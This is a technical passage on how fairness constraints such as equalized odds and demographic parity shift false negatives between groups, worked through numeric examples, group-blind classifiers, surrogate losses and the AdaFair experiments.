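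The way positives are divided between the groups affects which group gets the new false negatives. Suppose the overall base rate is still 10%, but it is 16% in the hard group and 4% in the easy group, and each group's curve stays the same. With no constraint, the most accurate classifier rejects everyone in the easy group, because at a base rate of 4%, accepting people improves accuracy only where the curve's slope is above 24. It keeps the hard group at (0.1, 0.6). Under equalized odds, the most accurate classifier again rejects everyone in both groups. The easy group was already rejected without the constraint, so this time all the new false negatives are in the hard group.

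### Randomized decisions

Curves based on real scores are smoother, and the result is usually less extreme. The 12,000 people in the earlier example have an overall base rate of 26.7%, which makes the required slope 2.75. Group B's curve has that slope at a threshold of 0.407, where the TPR is 32.4% and the FPR is 7.3%.

Group A can't match both of those rates with a single threshold. At an FPR of 7.3%, its TPR would be 37.8%, which is too high. Hardt and colleagues solve this with two thresholds. The classifier accepts everyone above the upper one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and decides at random in between. For group A, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 work if the classifier accepts about 56% of the people between them.

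| | No constraint | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 1,875 | 1,681 |
| FNR, group A | 50.0% | 67.6% |
| FNR, group B | 81.3% | 67.6% |
| FNR, overall | 61.7% | 67.6% |
| FPR, group A | 12.5% | 7.3% |
| FPR, group B | 3.1% | 7.3% |
| FPR, overall | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| Total errors | 2,625 | 2,805 |

Equalized odds raises the overall FNR by about six points, compared with two to four points for the three constraints in the previous section. It adds 187 false negatives and removes seven false positives. In group A, the classifier randomly rejects about 560 of the 1,260 people with scores between 0.5 and 0.8. About 350 of the people it rejects are truly positive.

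Random rejections are hard to defend to the people they affect, and some developers remove them. *Preoperative prediction model for risk of readmission after total joint replacement surgery* used the threshold optimizer in Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, which produces two weighted thresholds per group. The researchers wanted each patient to get the same prediction every time, so they replaced each pair with its weighted average.

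A single threshold puts the group back on its own curve, so the error rates generally no longer match exactly. In the example, group A's average threshold of 0.633 gives an FNR of 69.5% and an FPR of 4.9%. Removing the randomness adds false negatives and breaks the constraint, although the groups' error rates differ by only about two percentage points.

The classifier also needs group membership as an input, because it randomizes decisions in only one group. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) gives an extreme example in which two groups are the same size and half of each is positive. The classifier receives one clue about the label, which is always right in the first group but sometimes wrong in the second.

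Suppose the clue is wrong 10% of the time in the second group. A classifier that follows the clue is wrong for 5% of people overall. If the classifier's inputs include each person's group, it can satisfy equalized odds by reversing a random 10% of its predictions in the first group, which raises the overall error rate to 10%. *Beyond Blackwell* proves that if the clue is the only input, the classifier can satisfy equalized odds only by ignoring the clue, which raises the error rate to 50%.

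### Limits on accuracy

Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, proved an upper limit on accuracy that applies to any classifier. For each group, let D be the largest difference between TPR and FPR that any classifier can achieve. Under exact equalized odds,

accuracy ≤ max(b, 1 − b) + min(b, 1 − b) × (the smaller group's D)

Here "smaller" refers to the value of D, not to the size of the group. In the earlier example, D is 0.75 for the easy group and 0.5 for the hard group. At a base rate of 50%, the formula gives an accuracy limit of 75%, which the best common classifier reaches. At a base rate of 10%, the limit is 95%, but the best common classifier rejects everyone and is only 90% accurate. When positives are rare, the limit can therefore be higher than any common classifier can reach.

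Zhong and Tandon also estimated that equalized odds lowers the limit from 80.1% to 69.5% on COMPAS, from 81.4% to 72.4% on law school data, and from 91.4% to 89.0% on Adult, a dataset for predicting income. Many positives may still be at risk on Adult despite the small drop, because only 24% of people in that dataset are positive and a classifier can miss many of them without losing much accuracy.

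The COMPAS estimate looks doubtful. Zhong and Tandon estimate D at 0.55 for all defendants together but only 0.31 and 0.34 within the two groups. For all three figures to be right, group membership would have to predict reoffending much better than Chouldechova's base rates suggest. Estimation error probably makes the drop in D within groups look larger than it is.

In Hardt and colleagues' study of credit scores, a lender kept 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity but only 80.2% under equalized odds. The scores were most accurate for white borrowers, but equalized odds prevented the lender from using that extra accuracy. The lender had to classify everyone "as poorly as the hardest group". Lending became more cautious than under equal opportunity, and people in every racial group who would not have defaulted were slightly less likely to get a loan. These refusals are false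 negatives if "positive" means not defaulting.

### An audit on census data

An audit tested equalized-odds thresholds on four prediction tasks based on US census data: whether a person earns more than $50,000, has a job, lives at the same address as a year earlier, or has public health insurance. The audit split the data by year and by state and repeated each split with five random seeds, for 560 combinations of task, split and seed. It compared ordinary logistic regression with four methods for reducing bias, including Fairlearn's threshold optimizer. Some runs hid some or all of the group labels, and the averages below include those runs.

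The threshold optimizer reduced the gap in error rates between subgroups defined by both race and sex by 8.7 points on average. It also reduced accuracy by 13.3 points, far more than any other method. Accuracy fell by between 9 and 12 points on three tasks and by 22.8 points on the address task. Balanced accuracy, which is one minus the balanced error, fell by 5.7 points.

The audit also looked for harm to subgroups defined by both race and sex, which a comparison by race alone or sex alone would miss. The optimizer narrowed a gap by race or by sex in 15,147 cases. In 94.2% of them, the gap between the combined subgroups widened or accuracy in the worst-off subgroup fell. For comparison, the same happened in 55.0% of cases where a gap narrowed by chance between runs of the same unconstrained model with different seeds.

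This comparison exaggerates the harm to particular subgroups, because the optimizer made predictions worse for nearly everyone. Accuracy fell about as much in the whole population as in the worst-off subgroup. Overall accuracy stayed within one point of the unconstrained model's in only 256 of the 15,147 cases (1.7%). Setbacks occurred in 61.7% of those 256 cases, which is not clearly different from the baseline. The audit calls this general loss of accuracy levelling down, but it measured accuracy, and a group can lose accuracy while one of its two error rates improves.

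The audit's tables of average effects omit false negative rates, false positive rates and selection rates, so they don't directly show which errors increased. But balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points, which means that the false negative and false positive rates together rose by about 11.5 points. The loss in ordinary accuracy is the average of the changes in those two rates, weighted by the base rate, so it could not exceed 11.5 points if neither rate ever fell. It was 13.3 points, so at least one rate must have fallen in some runs.

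This probably happened because the optimizer maximized balanced accuracy, for which the required slope is 1 at any base rate, while the logistic regression it adjusted was trained for ordinary accuracy. Switching from ordinary to balanced accuracy leads a classifier to accept more people when positives are in the minority and fewer when they are in the majority. Some of the lost accuracy therefore came from the new objective and not from equalized odds.

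False negatives probably increased on the address task, where accuracy fell most. Its positive class is people who have not moved, and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that most people don't move in a given year. On tasks with fewer positives than negatives, the same switch would tend to reduce false negatives.

A single summary score can also hide which type of error increased. In *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments*, equalized-odds thresholds reduced the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, by an average of 0.06. Either more false negatives or more false positives could have caused that drop.

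## Classifiers that may not use group membership

Separate thresholds and group-specific randomization work only if the classifier can use each person's group membership. Lenders and employers often can't supply this information, because the law forbids its use or because they never collected it. Without it, a fairness constraint can raise false negatives in both groups, including the group with the lower selection rate.

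### Why group membership may be off limits

Lenders in the United States must follow Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* generally forbids creditors to consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction". Its *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* also bars them from asking about these traits, with exceptions such as mortgage reporting and self-tests of compliance. For employment tests, the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2011) makes it unlawful to "use different cutoff scores" by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which almost exactly describes setting a separate threshold for each group.

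Yang and colleagues note that a clinical model may have good reason to use a patient's sex, because disease risk can depend on it. They add that some jurisdictions restrict even the collection of sensitive data, and that applicants may decline to disclose it.

A developer can sometimes use group membership during training but withhold it from the finished classifier. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call such methods disparate learning processes. The results below assume the developer does this. If the training data also lack group membership, the developer can't measure the gap directly, and Zeng and colleagues do not address that problem.

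### A threshold for each kind of applicant

A group-blind classifier has to treat applicants with the same features alike. It can make acceptance easier or harder only for everyone with a given combination of features, and most combinations occur in both groups.

Zeng and colleagues derive the most accurate rule of this type. Let x be an applicant's features, and let the score be the probability of a positive label given those features alone. Under demographic parity, the classifier accepts the applicant if

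score > 1/2 + (t/2) × w(x)

where w(x) = Pr(a | x)/pₐ − Pr(b | x)/p_b

The symbols a, b, pₐ, p_b and t have the same meanings as in the group-aware formula. The weight w(x) is positive if group a is overrepresented among people with features x. Yang and colleagues call these people advantaged-like, and the constraint raises their threshold. The constraint lowers the threshold for disadvantaged-like people, whose w(x) is negative, and leaves it at 1/2 where w(x) is zero.

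If the features fully determine group membership, w(x) equals 1/pₐ for one group and −1/p_b for the other, and the rule becomes the usual pair of group thresholds. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) uses the same reduction for models that predict a number instead of a class.

A classifier that must satisfy a fairness constraint without using group membership in effect estimates each applicant's group from the other features and acts on that estimate. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove this for predictions of a number, such as a salary. They show that the best prediction under demographic parity depends on both the expected outcome and an estimate of group membership, which they describe as indirect disparate treatment. Under equal opportunity, *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*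 (2024) finds that the threshold shifts further the more strongly the features indicate the group.

For a small t, the change in false negatives as a share of the population is again about (t/4) × (gₐ − g_b), as for group-aware classifiers, but gₐ and g_b are now the densities of the group-blind scores at 1/2. The formula is the same because the average of w(x) over everyone near the threshold, multiplied by the density of scores there, equals gₐ − g_b.

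A group-aware constraint can't lower the disadvantaged group's selection rate, but a small group-blind adjustment lowers it if w(x) is positive on average among that group's members near the threshold. This happens when most of them look like members of the other group.

### Three kinds of applicant

Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, and the classifier can distinguish three kinds of applicant:

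| Kind | Truly positive | Group A | Group B | Share of the kind in group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Middle | 55% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Weak | 10% | 400 | 700 | 36% |

Without a constraint, the most accurate classifier accepts the strong and middle kinds, because more than half of each is positive. It selects 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

The groups have equal numbers of strong applicants, but group A has 300 more middle applicants and 300 fewer weak applicants than group B. Selection rates are therefore equal only if the classifier accepts middle and weak applicants at the same rate.

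If the classifier accepts everyone of both the weak and middle kinds, adding the weak kind brings in 110 positives and 990 negatives, for 880 extra errors. If it rejects both, dropping the middle kind turns away 275 positives and 225 negatives, for only 50 extra errors. Accepting a random fraction of both would add a number of errors between these two, so the most accurate classifier under parity drops the middle kind entirely.

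| | No constraint | Group-blind parity | Group-aware parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, group A | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Selected, group B | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| FNR, group A | 9.1% | 59.1% | 46.6% |
| FNR, group B | 23.0% | 41.0% | 23.0% |
| FNR, overall | 14.8% | 51.7% | 36.9% |
| FPR, overall | 21.1% | 3.2% | 10.4% |
| Total errors | 375 | 425 | 405 |

The group-blind constraint more than triples the overall FNR and nearly doubles group B's, without benefiting anyone in group B. The whole increase in group B comes from its 100 middle applicants, 55 of whom are truly positive. Yang and colleagues call such people masked candidates, because they belong to one group but have features more typical of the other. The classifier is stricter with middle applicants because 80% of them belong to group A, and it can't exempt the 20% in group B without using group membership.

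A group-aware classifier could reach parity with the fewest added errors by rejecting 300 of group A's 400 middle applicants at random and leaving group B's decisions unchanged. The overall FNR would still rise to 36.9%, so the ban on using group membership accounts for only some of the extra false negatives, namely all of those in group B and some of those in group A.

Masked candidates can also benefit. Suppose 49% of the weak kind were positive instead of 10%. Accepting them all would then add only 22 errors, while rejecting the middle kind would add 50, so the most accurate classifier under parity would accept everyone. The overall FNR would fall from 45.9% to zero and the FPR would rise from 32.1% to 100%. The masked candidates here are the 400 weak applicants in group A, whom the classifier accepts because most people like them belong to group B. The most accurate classifier changes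 when about 47.7% of the weak kind is positive, so a small change in the labels of one kind of applicant can switch it from rejecting most people to accepting everyone.

### When both groups' rates move together

Yang and colleagues give general conditions for both outcomes. They compare what it costs to narrow the gap through different applicants. Rejecting a previously accepted applicant with score s adds 2s − 1 errors on average, and it narrows the gap in proportion to w(x). The number of errors per unit of gap closed is

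price(x) = (2s − 1)/w(x)

The formula also works for accepting a disadvantaged-like applicant whom the classifier had rejected, because the numerator and denominator are then both negative. Yang and colleagues use half this ratio, which doesn't affect the comparisons. The ratio is negative for advantaged-like people whom the classifier already rejects and disadvantaged-like people whom it already accepts, so their decisions won't change.

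As the constraint tightens, the classifier first changes the decisions that add the least error per unit of reduction in the disparity between groups. In the example, this ratio is 0.083 for the middle kind and 1.47 for the weak kind, but the weak kind's ratio would be 0.037 if 49% of that kind were positive.

Let A_max and A_min be the highest and lowest prices among advantaged-like applicants, and B_max and B_min the same for disadvantaged-like applicants. The theorem covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality, with w(x) adapted to the constraint:

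- If A_max ≤ B_min, the constrained rate falls or stays the same in both groups.
- If B_max < A_min, the constrained rate rises or stays the same in both groups.

Under the condition A_max ≤ B_min, every advantaged-like rejection closes the gap at least as efficiently as any disadvantaged-like acceptance. The classifier can therefore close the gap by rejecting people, without accepting anyone new. These rejections affect both groups because they include masked members of the disadvantaged group. Neither group gains true positives, so neither group's FNR can fall, whichever of the three rates the constraint equalizes. Under the mirror condition, the classifier only accepts new people, so neither group's FNR can rise and neither group's FPR can fall.

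(The theorem assumes that scores don't pile up on single values, as they do in the example. Spreading each kind's scores out slightly would give nearly the same result.)

Precision no longer has to move in opposite directions in the two groups. In the example, rejecting the middle kind raises precision from 67% to 90% in group A and from 78% to 90% in group B. But Yang and colleagues show that precision can also fall, even when the only change is that the classifier rejects more people. Whom it rejects depends on w(x) as well as on the score, so it may reject better candidates than those it keeps.

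### Penalties for looking like the other group

Suppose two applicants come from a population with two equally large groups. One has a score of 0.60 and features that imply an 80% chance of belonging to the advantaged group. The other has a score of 0.55 and features that are equally common in both groups. If t is 0.2, the first applicant's threshold is 0.62 and the second's is 0.50, so the classifier rejects the applicant with the higher score and accepts the other. This can happen even if both belong to the disadvantaged group, whereas group-aware thresholds never reverse the order of two people in the same group. Divol and Gaucher prove that the best group-blind predictions of a numerical outcome generally don't preserve the order within a group either.

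Lipton and colleagues used 2,000 simulated job applicants to demonstrate the problem. The simulated employer had hired on work experience alone, and women averaged about 5 years, compared with 11 for men. Women also had longer hair, which played no part in hiring. Lipton and colleagues then trained a classifier with a parity constraint designed by Zafar and colleagues, which uses gender in training but not in the final decisions.

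The classifier came close to equal hiring rates by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience and accepted several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them hired. Under the formula that generated the labels, an applicant with 12 years of experience has a 98.9% chance of a positive label. The rejected women were almost certainly false negatives, and they were among the best-qualified members of the group the constraint was meant to help.

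The second experiment used real applications from about 9,000 students to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly the same rate, so Lipton and colleagues created a disparity by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features were only weakly predictive of gender. A model trained to predict gender from them had an AUC of 0.59, meaning that it ranked a random man and a random woman in the correct order 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

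Even so, the constraint changed 43 students' outcomes from admission to rejection. Five of them were women whose other features resembled those of male applicants, which shows that the constraint can harm masked candidates when the features only weakly indicate group membership. The count doesn't show how many of the 43 deserved admission.

The constraint also had limited success in equalizing selection rates. It raised the lower rate from 71.4% to 77.6% of the higher one, which was the most the method could achieve. Separate thresholds for men and women raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than one percentage point.

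*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how the admissions classifier had learned to favour applicants to subfields that more women had historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and to penalize applicants to male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. A constraint meant to help women would therefore make admission harder for a woman applying to study machine learning, and could discourage women from entering the field.

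More accurate predictions of group membership would reduce this unintended harm. If the lender or employer added a feature that revealed each applicant's group, the classifier could reproduce separate thresholds exactly, and group B's FNR in the three-kinds example would return to 23.0%. Lipton and colleagues point out that this gives developers an incentive to add features that predict the group but not the outcome. They also argue that such a classifier deserves as much legal suspicion as one that uses group membership openly.

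A US lending rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its effects (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). This takes away one legal reason for lenders to narrow gaps in approval rates. The official commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies if a creditor designs or applies them intending to advantage or disadvantage people by protected characteristic. A lender that builds parity into a group-blind model deliberately makes approval harder for applicants who resemble the advantaged group, so the prohibition might cover this practice, though the text doesn't mention such models. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association are challenging the removal of the effects test and two other changes in a lawsuit filed on October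 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

### How often both groups lose

Yang and colleagues' conditions are hard to meet. If there is a gap to close, the unconstrained classifier must accept some advantaged-like applicants, so A_max is above zero. The condition A_max ≤ B_min then requires B_min to be above zero too, which means that the classifier already rejects every disadvantaged-like applicant. By the same reasoning, the mirror condition requires it to already accept every advantaged-like applicant. A lender with thousands of applicants and dozens of features will rarely have a classifier that does either.

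The base rate affects which condition is more plausible. When positives are rare, most scores are below 1/2, so a classifier may well reject nearly everyone who is disadvantaged-like, which makes it easier for both groups to lose. When positives are common, the classifier is more likely to accept nearly everyone who is advantaged-like, which makes it easier for both groups to gain.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as equal opportunity in the three-kinds example shows. Strong applicants make up 59% of group B's positives but only 41% of group A's, so they count as disadvantaged-like. The classifier already accepts them, which makes B_min negative and violates the condition A_max ≤ B_min. Both groups still lose, because the optimal solution is to accept about 57% of the middle kind at random, which raises the FNR from 9.1% to 30.8% in group A and from 23.0% to 30.8% in group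 B. Strong applicants violate the condition without affecting the outcome, because lowering the threshold doesn't change decisions for people already above it.

When neither condition holds, the direction can depend on how strict the constraint is. Yang and colleagues note that a group's rate may be below its original level at a loose tolerance and above it at a tight one. This could happen if the classifier first drops an advantaged-like kind, losing little accuracy, and later has to add a disadvantaged-like kind, losing more.

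Lipton and colleagues offer a little evidence of how often these patterns occur in real data. They report selection rates before and after applying the constraint on five public datasets. In one, where "positive" means that a customer leaves the company, the selection rate went from 15% to 16% for married customers and from 30% to 19% for the rest, so the gap closed almost entirely through fewer positive predictions. They don't report false negative rates, but the accuracy, base rates and selection rates imply that the overall FNR rose from about 45% to about 56%, give or take a few points for rounding.

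Both groups' selection rates fell slightly on an income dataset and roughly doubled on a credit default dataset. Neither result is a good example of the theorem, because the ratio between the rates moved slightly further from parity in both cases and the training method only approximates the best classifier. None of the five datasets showed both groups' selection rates falling while the ratio moved closer to parity.

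## Training for overall accuracy when positives are rare

The earlier examples assumed that the scores were correct and that the developer chose the best thresholds for them. In practice, developers often train a model by minimizing a single number, such as the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for the gap between groups. When positives are rare, a classifier that rejects everyone does well on both parts, because its error rate is only the base rate and its gap is zero under all four constraints. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi (2019) warned in *AdaFair* that a fairness method can approach this solution and meet its constraint by misclassifying most of the rarer class.

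### How little it costs to reject everyone

Suppose 6% of 10,000 people are positive, with 300 positives in each of two equal groups. A useful classifier correctly selects 165 of the positives in the first group and 135 in the second, and it wrongly selects 47 people from each group. It makes 394 errors (3.9%), and the groups' true positive rates are 55% and 45%. A classifier that rejects everyone makes 600 errors (6%), but it has no gap between the groups because both true positive rates are 0%.

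Suppose training minimizes the error rate plus λ times the gap in true positive rates. The useful classifier's error rate is 2.1 points lower, but its gap is 10 points larger, so it has the worse objective value once λ exceeds 0.21. The table repeats the comparison for a population with 46% positives and for balanced error, with the classifier's TPR and FPR unchanged.

| Measure of error | Useful classifier | Rejecting everyone | λ at which they tie |
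|---|---|---|---|
| Total error, 6% positives | 3.9% | 6% | 0.21 |
| Total error, 46% positives | 23.5% | 46% | 2.2 |
| Balanced error, any base rate | 25.5% | 50% | 2.45 |

With 6% positives, a penalty about a tenth as heavy is enough to make rejecting everyone the better of the two.

There are other options, though. A classifier that may use group membership could reject a random 18% of the people it now selects from the first group. Both groups would then have a TPR of 45%, and the total would be about 415 errors, far fewer than 600. Rejecting everyone is mainly a danger when training can't reach a solution like this one, perhaps because the model is too simple or may not use group membership. (Under equalized odds it can also be the true optimum, if one group is hard enough to predict.)

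### Smooth stand-ins for the gap

Most training algorithms improve a model in small steps, following the slope of the objective. The true gap between groups gives them no slope to follow, because a tiny change in the model usually changes nobody's decision. Developers therefore replace each yes-or-no decision with a surrogate, a smooth function of the model's raw output. This output is called the margin, and the classifier accepts a person if it is positive and rejects them if it is negative.

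The simplest surrogate is the margin itself, in which case the constraint equalizes the groups' average margins instead of their selection rates. Zafar and colleagues' parity constraint works this way, and Lipton and colleagues used it in their hiring simulation.

Average margins are a poor guide to decisions. Dividing every margin by 100 removes 99% of the difference between the groups' averages without changing any decision. Shrinking margins does worsen the accuracy part of the training objective, because correct predictions become less confident. But under a heavy penalty, the best compromise may be a model that gives nearly everyone the same output.

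In *Fair and Accurate Regression*, Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024) plotted the true objective and two common approximations of it, the linear one and a hinge-shaped one by Wu and colleagues, on a toy dataset with two features. Both approximations had their minimum close to the point where all feature weights are zero, which Deza and colleagues call "trivially fair and uninformative". Their own tighter approximation gave a better trade-off at every penalty strength they tried.

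When a model gives everyone nearly the same score, the base rate determines its decisions. A logistic regression with no useful features gives everyone a score equal to the base rate. If the base rate is 6%, that score is below the usual 0.5 threshold, so the model rejects everyone.

Partial shrinkage also adds false negatives. Suppose the penalty pulls each person's log-odds halfway towards the log-odds of the base rate. With 6% positives, someone whose score should be 80% gets 34%, and the classifier accepts only people whose score should be above 94%. With 50% positives, the same shrinkage changes no decisions.

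Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, found two further problems with the linear surrogate. The first concerns the intercept, the constant that a model adds to everyone's margin. Changing it moves both groups' averages equally, so the surrogate stays the same while the number of people accepted, and the true gap, can change a great deal. The number accepted therefore depends on the accuracy term, not the fairness term, and the accuracy term favours few acceptances when positives are rare.

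The second problem affects flexible models, which can satisfy the surrogate by changing a few margins. If the average margin of a group of 100 people is 0.5 too low, adding 50 to the margin of one person who was already accepted closes the difference. No decision changes, so neither the true gap nor the number of false negatives changes. Lohaus and colleagues saw signs of this in a test on 1,000 people from the Adult income dataset. With a complex model, tightening the fairness tolerance had no effect on the true gap.

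They then compared several methods on six datasets, with ten repetitions each and without group membership as an input. On Adult, every method that came close to demographic parity had learned a nearly constant classifier. The most accurate constant classifier there predicts that nobody earns more than $50,000, which gives an error rate of about 24% and a false negative rate of 100%.

A loose surrogate can't be the whole explanation, because one of the methods was Lohaus and colleagues' own, which adjusts the penalty until the true gap is close to zero. On two other datasets, Dutch census records and celebrity photographs, that method came close to parity and lost only a little accuracy.

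### Tighter stand-ins and heavier penalties

Later work has mostly tried to make surrogates follow the true gap more closely. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) calls the difference between the two the "surrogate-fairness gap" and finds that unbounded surrogates, such as the linear one, are unstable. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, use S-shaped functions that stay between 0 and 1. If the function's value for every person is within 0.05 of 0 or 1, and the groups' average values differ by at most 0.02, the true gap in selection rates can't be much more than 7 percentage points.

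Khatti and colleagues also replace the penalty with a hard limit on the surrogate. In their experiments, raising the penalty weight to narrow the gap further could reduce accuracy sharply, while a hard limit reduced it much less.

A tight surrogate still permits the reject-everyone solution. If its values are all close to 0, the groups' averages are nearly equal and so are their selection rates. The guarantee limits only the gap between those rates, so false negatives can still be high. Tight surrogates can also be fragile. Deza and colleagues found that models trained with them often left many people with margins near zero, so small changes in the data could reverse the decisions about them and reopen the gap.

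Rare positives also limit how heavy a penalty can be before the objective breaks down. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, work this out for a group-blind logistic regression with a linear parity penalty. Let s be a person's true score, q the probability that the person belongs to the advantaged group given their features, and p that group's share of the population. Training aims for an adjusted score of

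s − λ(q − p)

This score must stay between 0 and 1. For someone with a true score of 0.01, q = 0.7 and p = 0.5, this score becomes negative once λ exceeds 0.05. No finite margin corresponds to a negative score, so a sufficiently flexible model can keep lowering the objective by making that person's margin ever more negative.

For someone who resembles the disadvantaged group equally strongly (a q of 0.3), the adjusted score rises instead, and reaches 1 only when λ is almost 5. When positives are rare, many people have scores near 0 and few have scores near 1, so this runaway pressure is mostly towards rejection. It acts directly on people who are nearly all true negatives. But in a model with few parameters, lowering their margins can also lower the margins of similar people who are positive.

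Song and colleagues checked the limit on λ in a simulation where half the labels were positive and the limit was 1.18. The trained classifier stayed close to the best possible one when λ was below the limit and quickly became worse above it.

### The AdaFair experiments

Iosifidis and Ntoutsi ran an early set of experiments on how fairness methods behave when positives are rare. Their method, AdaFair, builds on AdaBoost, which trains a sequence of very simple classifiers and combines their votes. Each new classifier gives more weight to people the previous one misclassified. AdaFair adds further weight for misclassified people in whichever group currently has the higher error rate, treating positives and negatives separately.

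After training, AdaFair keeps the number of simple classifiers that minimizes the balanced error plus the gap, where the gap is the difference in false negative rates plus the difference in false positive rates. If it used total error instead, with 6% positives, a combination that rejects everyone would score 0.06 because its gap is zero. Any alternative with a gap above 0.06 would score worse, however few errors it made. With balanced error, rejecting everyone scores 0.5.

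The experiments covered four datasets:

| Dataset | People | Positive label | Positives | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,175 | Earns over $50,000 | 24% | Women and men |
| Bank | 40,004 | Subscribes to a term deposit | 11% | Married and other customers |
| COMPAS | 5,278 | Rearrested within two years | 46% | Women and men |
| KDD census | 299,285 | Earns over $50,000 | 6% | Women and men |

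Iosifidis and Ntoutsi split each dataset in half at random, trained on one half, tested on the other and averaged the results of ten such splits. They compared AdaFair with plain AdaBoost, which has no fairness constraint, and with two earlier methods that also aim for equalized odds. These were Zafar and colleagues' constrained logistic regression and a 2018 method by Krasanakis and colleagues that repeatedly reweights the training examples. Both minimize total error during training.

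On KDD census, Krasanakis and colleagues' method found fewer than 20% of the positives in each group, while AdaFair found more than 80%. Both reduced the gap between groups to about two points, from 28 for plain AdaBoost, so judged by the gap alone, they would have looked about the same. Zafar and colleagues' method failed to find workable parameters on this dataset.

On Bank, AdaFair's true positive rate (TPR) was about 33 points higher than that of the better earlier method, and its true negative rate was six or seven points lower. On Adult, its TPR was 29 points higher for women and 22 points higher for men. On COMPAS, where the classes are nearly balanced, the methods differed little.

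### Changing only the objective

AdaFair differs from the earlier methods in both its model and its objective, so these comparisons can't show which of the two matters. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi therefore ran another test that kept AdaFair's training the same and changed only the error measure used to choose the number of simple classifiers. *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* (Iosifidis, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2022) repeats the test with a revised AdaFair. The table shows how the results change, in percentage points, when balanced error replaces total error.

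| Dataset | TPR, 2019 | True negative rate, 2019 | TPR, 2022 | True negative rate, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (24% positive) | +15 to +18 | −5 | +11 to +12 | −4 to −5 |
| Bank (11%) | +56 | −8 to −9 | +16 | −1 to −2 |
| KDD census (6%) | +20 | −5 to −6 | +27 | −4 |

The choice of error measure made no significant difference on COMPAS. AdaFair kept the fairness gap small under both measures, so minimizing total error had been adding false negatives that the fairness constraint did not require.

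Both years show gains, but their sizes differ. The gain on Bank fell from 56 points to 16, and AdaFair's TPR on KDD census fell from above 80% to above 65% in 2022. The 2022 version no longer gave extra weight to confident mistakes, and it chose the number of simple classifiers using data held out from training. Either change could have contributed to the drop.

The percentages also make the trade look better than it is. Half of KDD census contains about 9,300 positives and 140,000 negatives, so a gain of 20 points in TPR finds about 1,900 more positives, while a loss of five or six points in the true negative rate adds between 7,000 and 8,400 false positives. That is roughly four false positives for each extra true positive. The ratio is about two with the 2022 figures, and it was slightly more than one on Bank in 2019. Minimizing balanced error on KDD census amounts to treating a missed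 positive as 15 times as bad as a false positive, and whether that is right depends on what the predictions are for.

### What the constraint adds

Plain AdaBoost, which had no fairness constraint, also missed many rare positives, so the constraint can account only for the additional positives that the fairness methods missed. For Bank, Iosifidis and Ntoutsi report that AdaBoost had a higher TPR than both earlier fairness methods. For Adult and KDD census, the TPR comparison has to be inferred from balanced accuracy. The table shows how many points each method was below AdaFair.

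| Dataset and year | Plain AdaBoost | Krasanakis and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 2019 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Adult, 2022 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| KDD census, 2019 | 18 | 25 | 7 |
| KDD census, 2022 | 17 | 22 | 5 |

(On Adult, Zafar and colleagues' method had the same shortfalls as Krasanakis and colleagues'.)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, so a difference of seven points means that their sum fell by 14 points. On KDD census, both AdaBoost and the method of Krasanakis and colleagues had true negative rates close to 100%, so nearly all of the fall was in the true positive rate. The excess there was therefore about 14 points in 2019 and 10 in 2022. On Adult, it was about six points in 2019 and four in 2022, assuming that the true negative rate didn't fall.

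The earlier methods thus produced excess false negatives on all three imbalanced datasets, but on Adult and KDD census this excess was the smaller part of the problem, since AdaBoost alone accounts for 60% to 80% of their shortfall relative to AdaFair. On COMPAS, the differences in balanced accuracy were too small to establish an excess.

Even the excess may not be entirely due to the constraint. Zafar and colleagues' method is a logistic regression, which might find fewer positives than AdaBoost if trained without the constraint. A cleaner test would compare each fairness method with the same model trained without its fairness term.

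The excess also depends on the constraint. In 2022, Iosifidis and colleagues tested a method that reaches demographic parity by shifting AdaBoost's decision boundary. On the KDD census dataset, the method's balanced accuracy was only about 1.5 percentage points below plain AdaBoost's.

Deep networks can also lose accuracy under a fairness constraint. In *Leveling down in computer vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found that existing fairness methods made image classifiers perform worse for every group, especially the best-performing ones. The extra errors need not be false negatives, however.

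Class imbalance can also create the gap that the constraint is meant to close. According to Ma and colleagues, when a group has few positives or few members overall, training fits the decision boundary mainly to everyone else. The boundary can then cut through that group's positives and lower its TPR. This can happen even in large samples.

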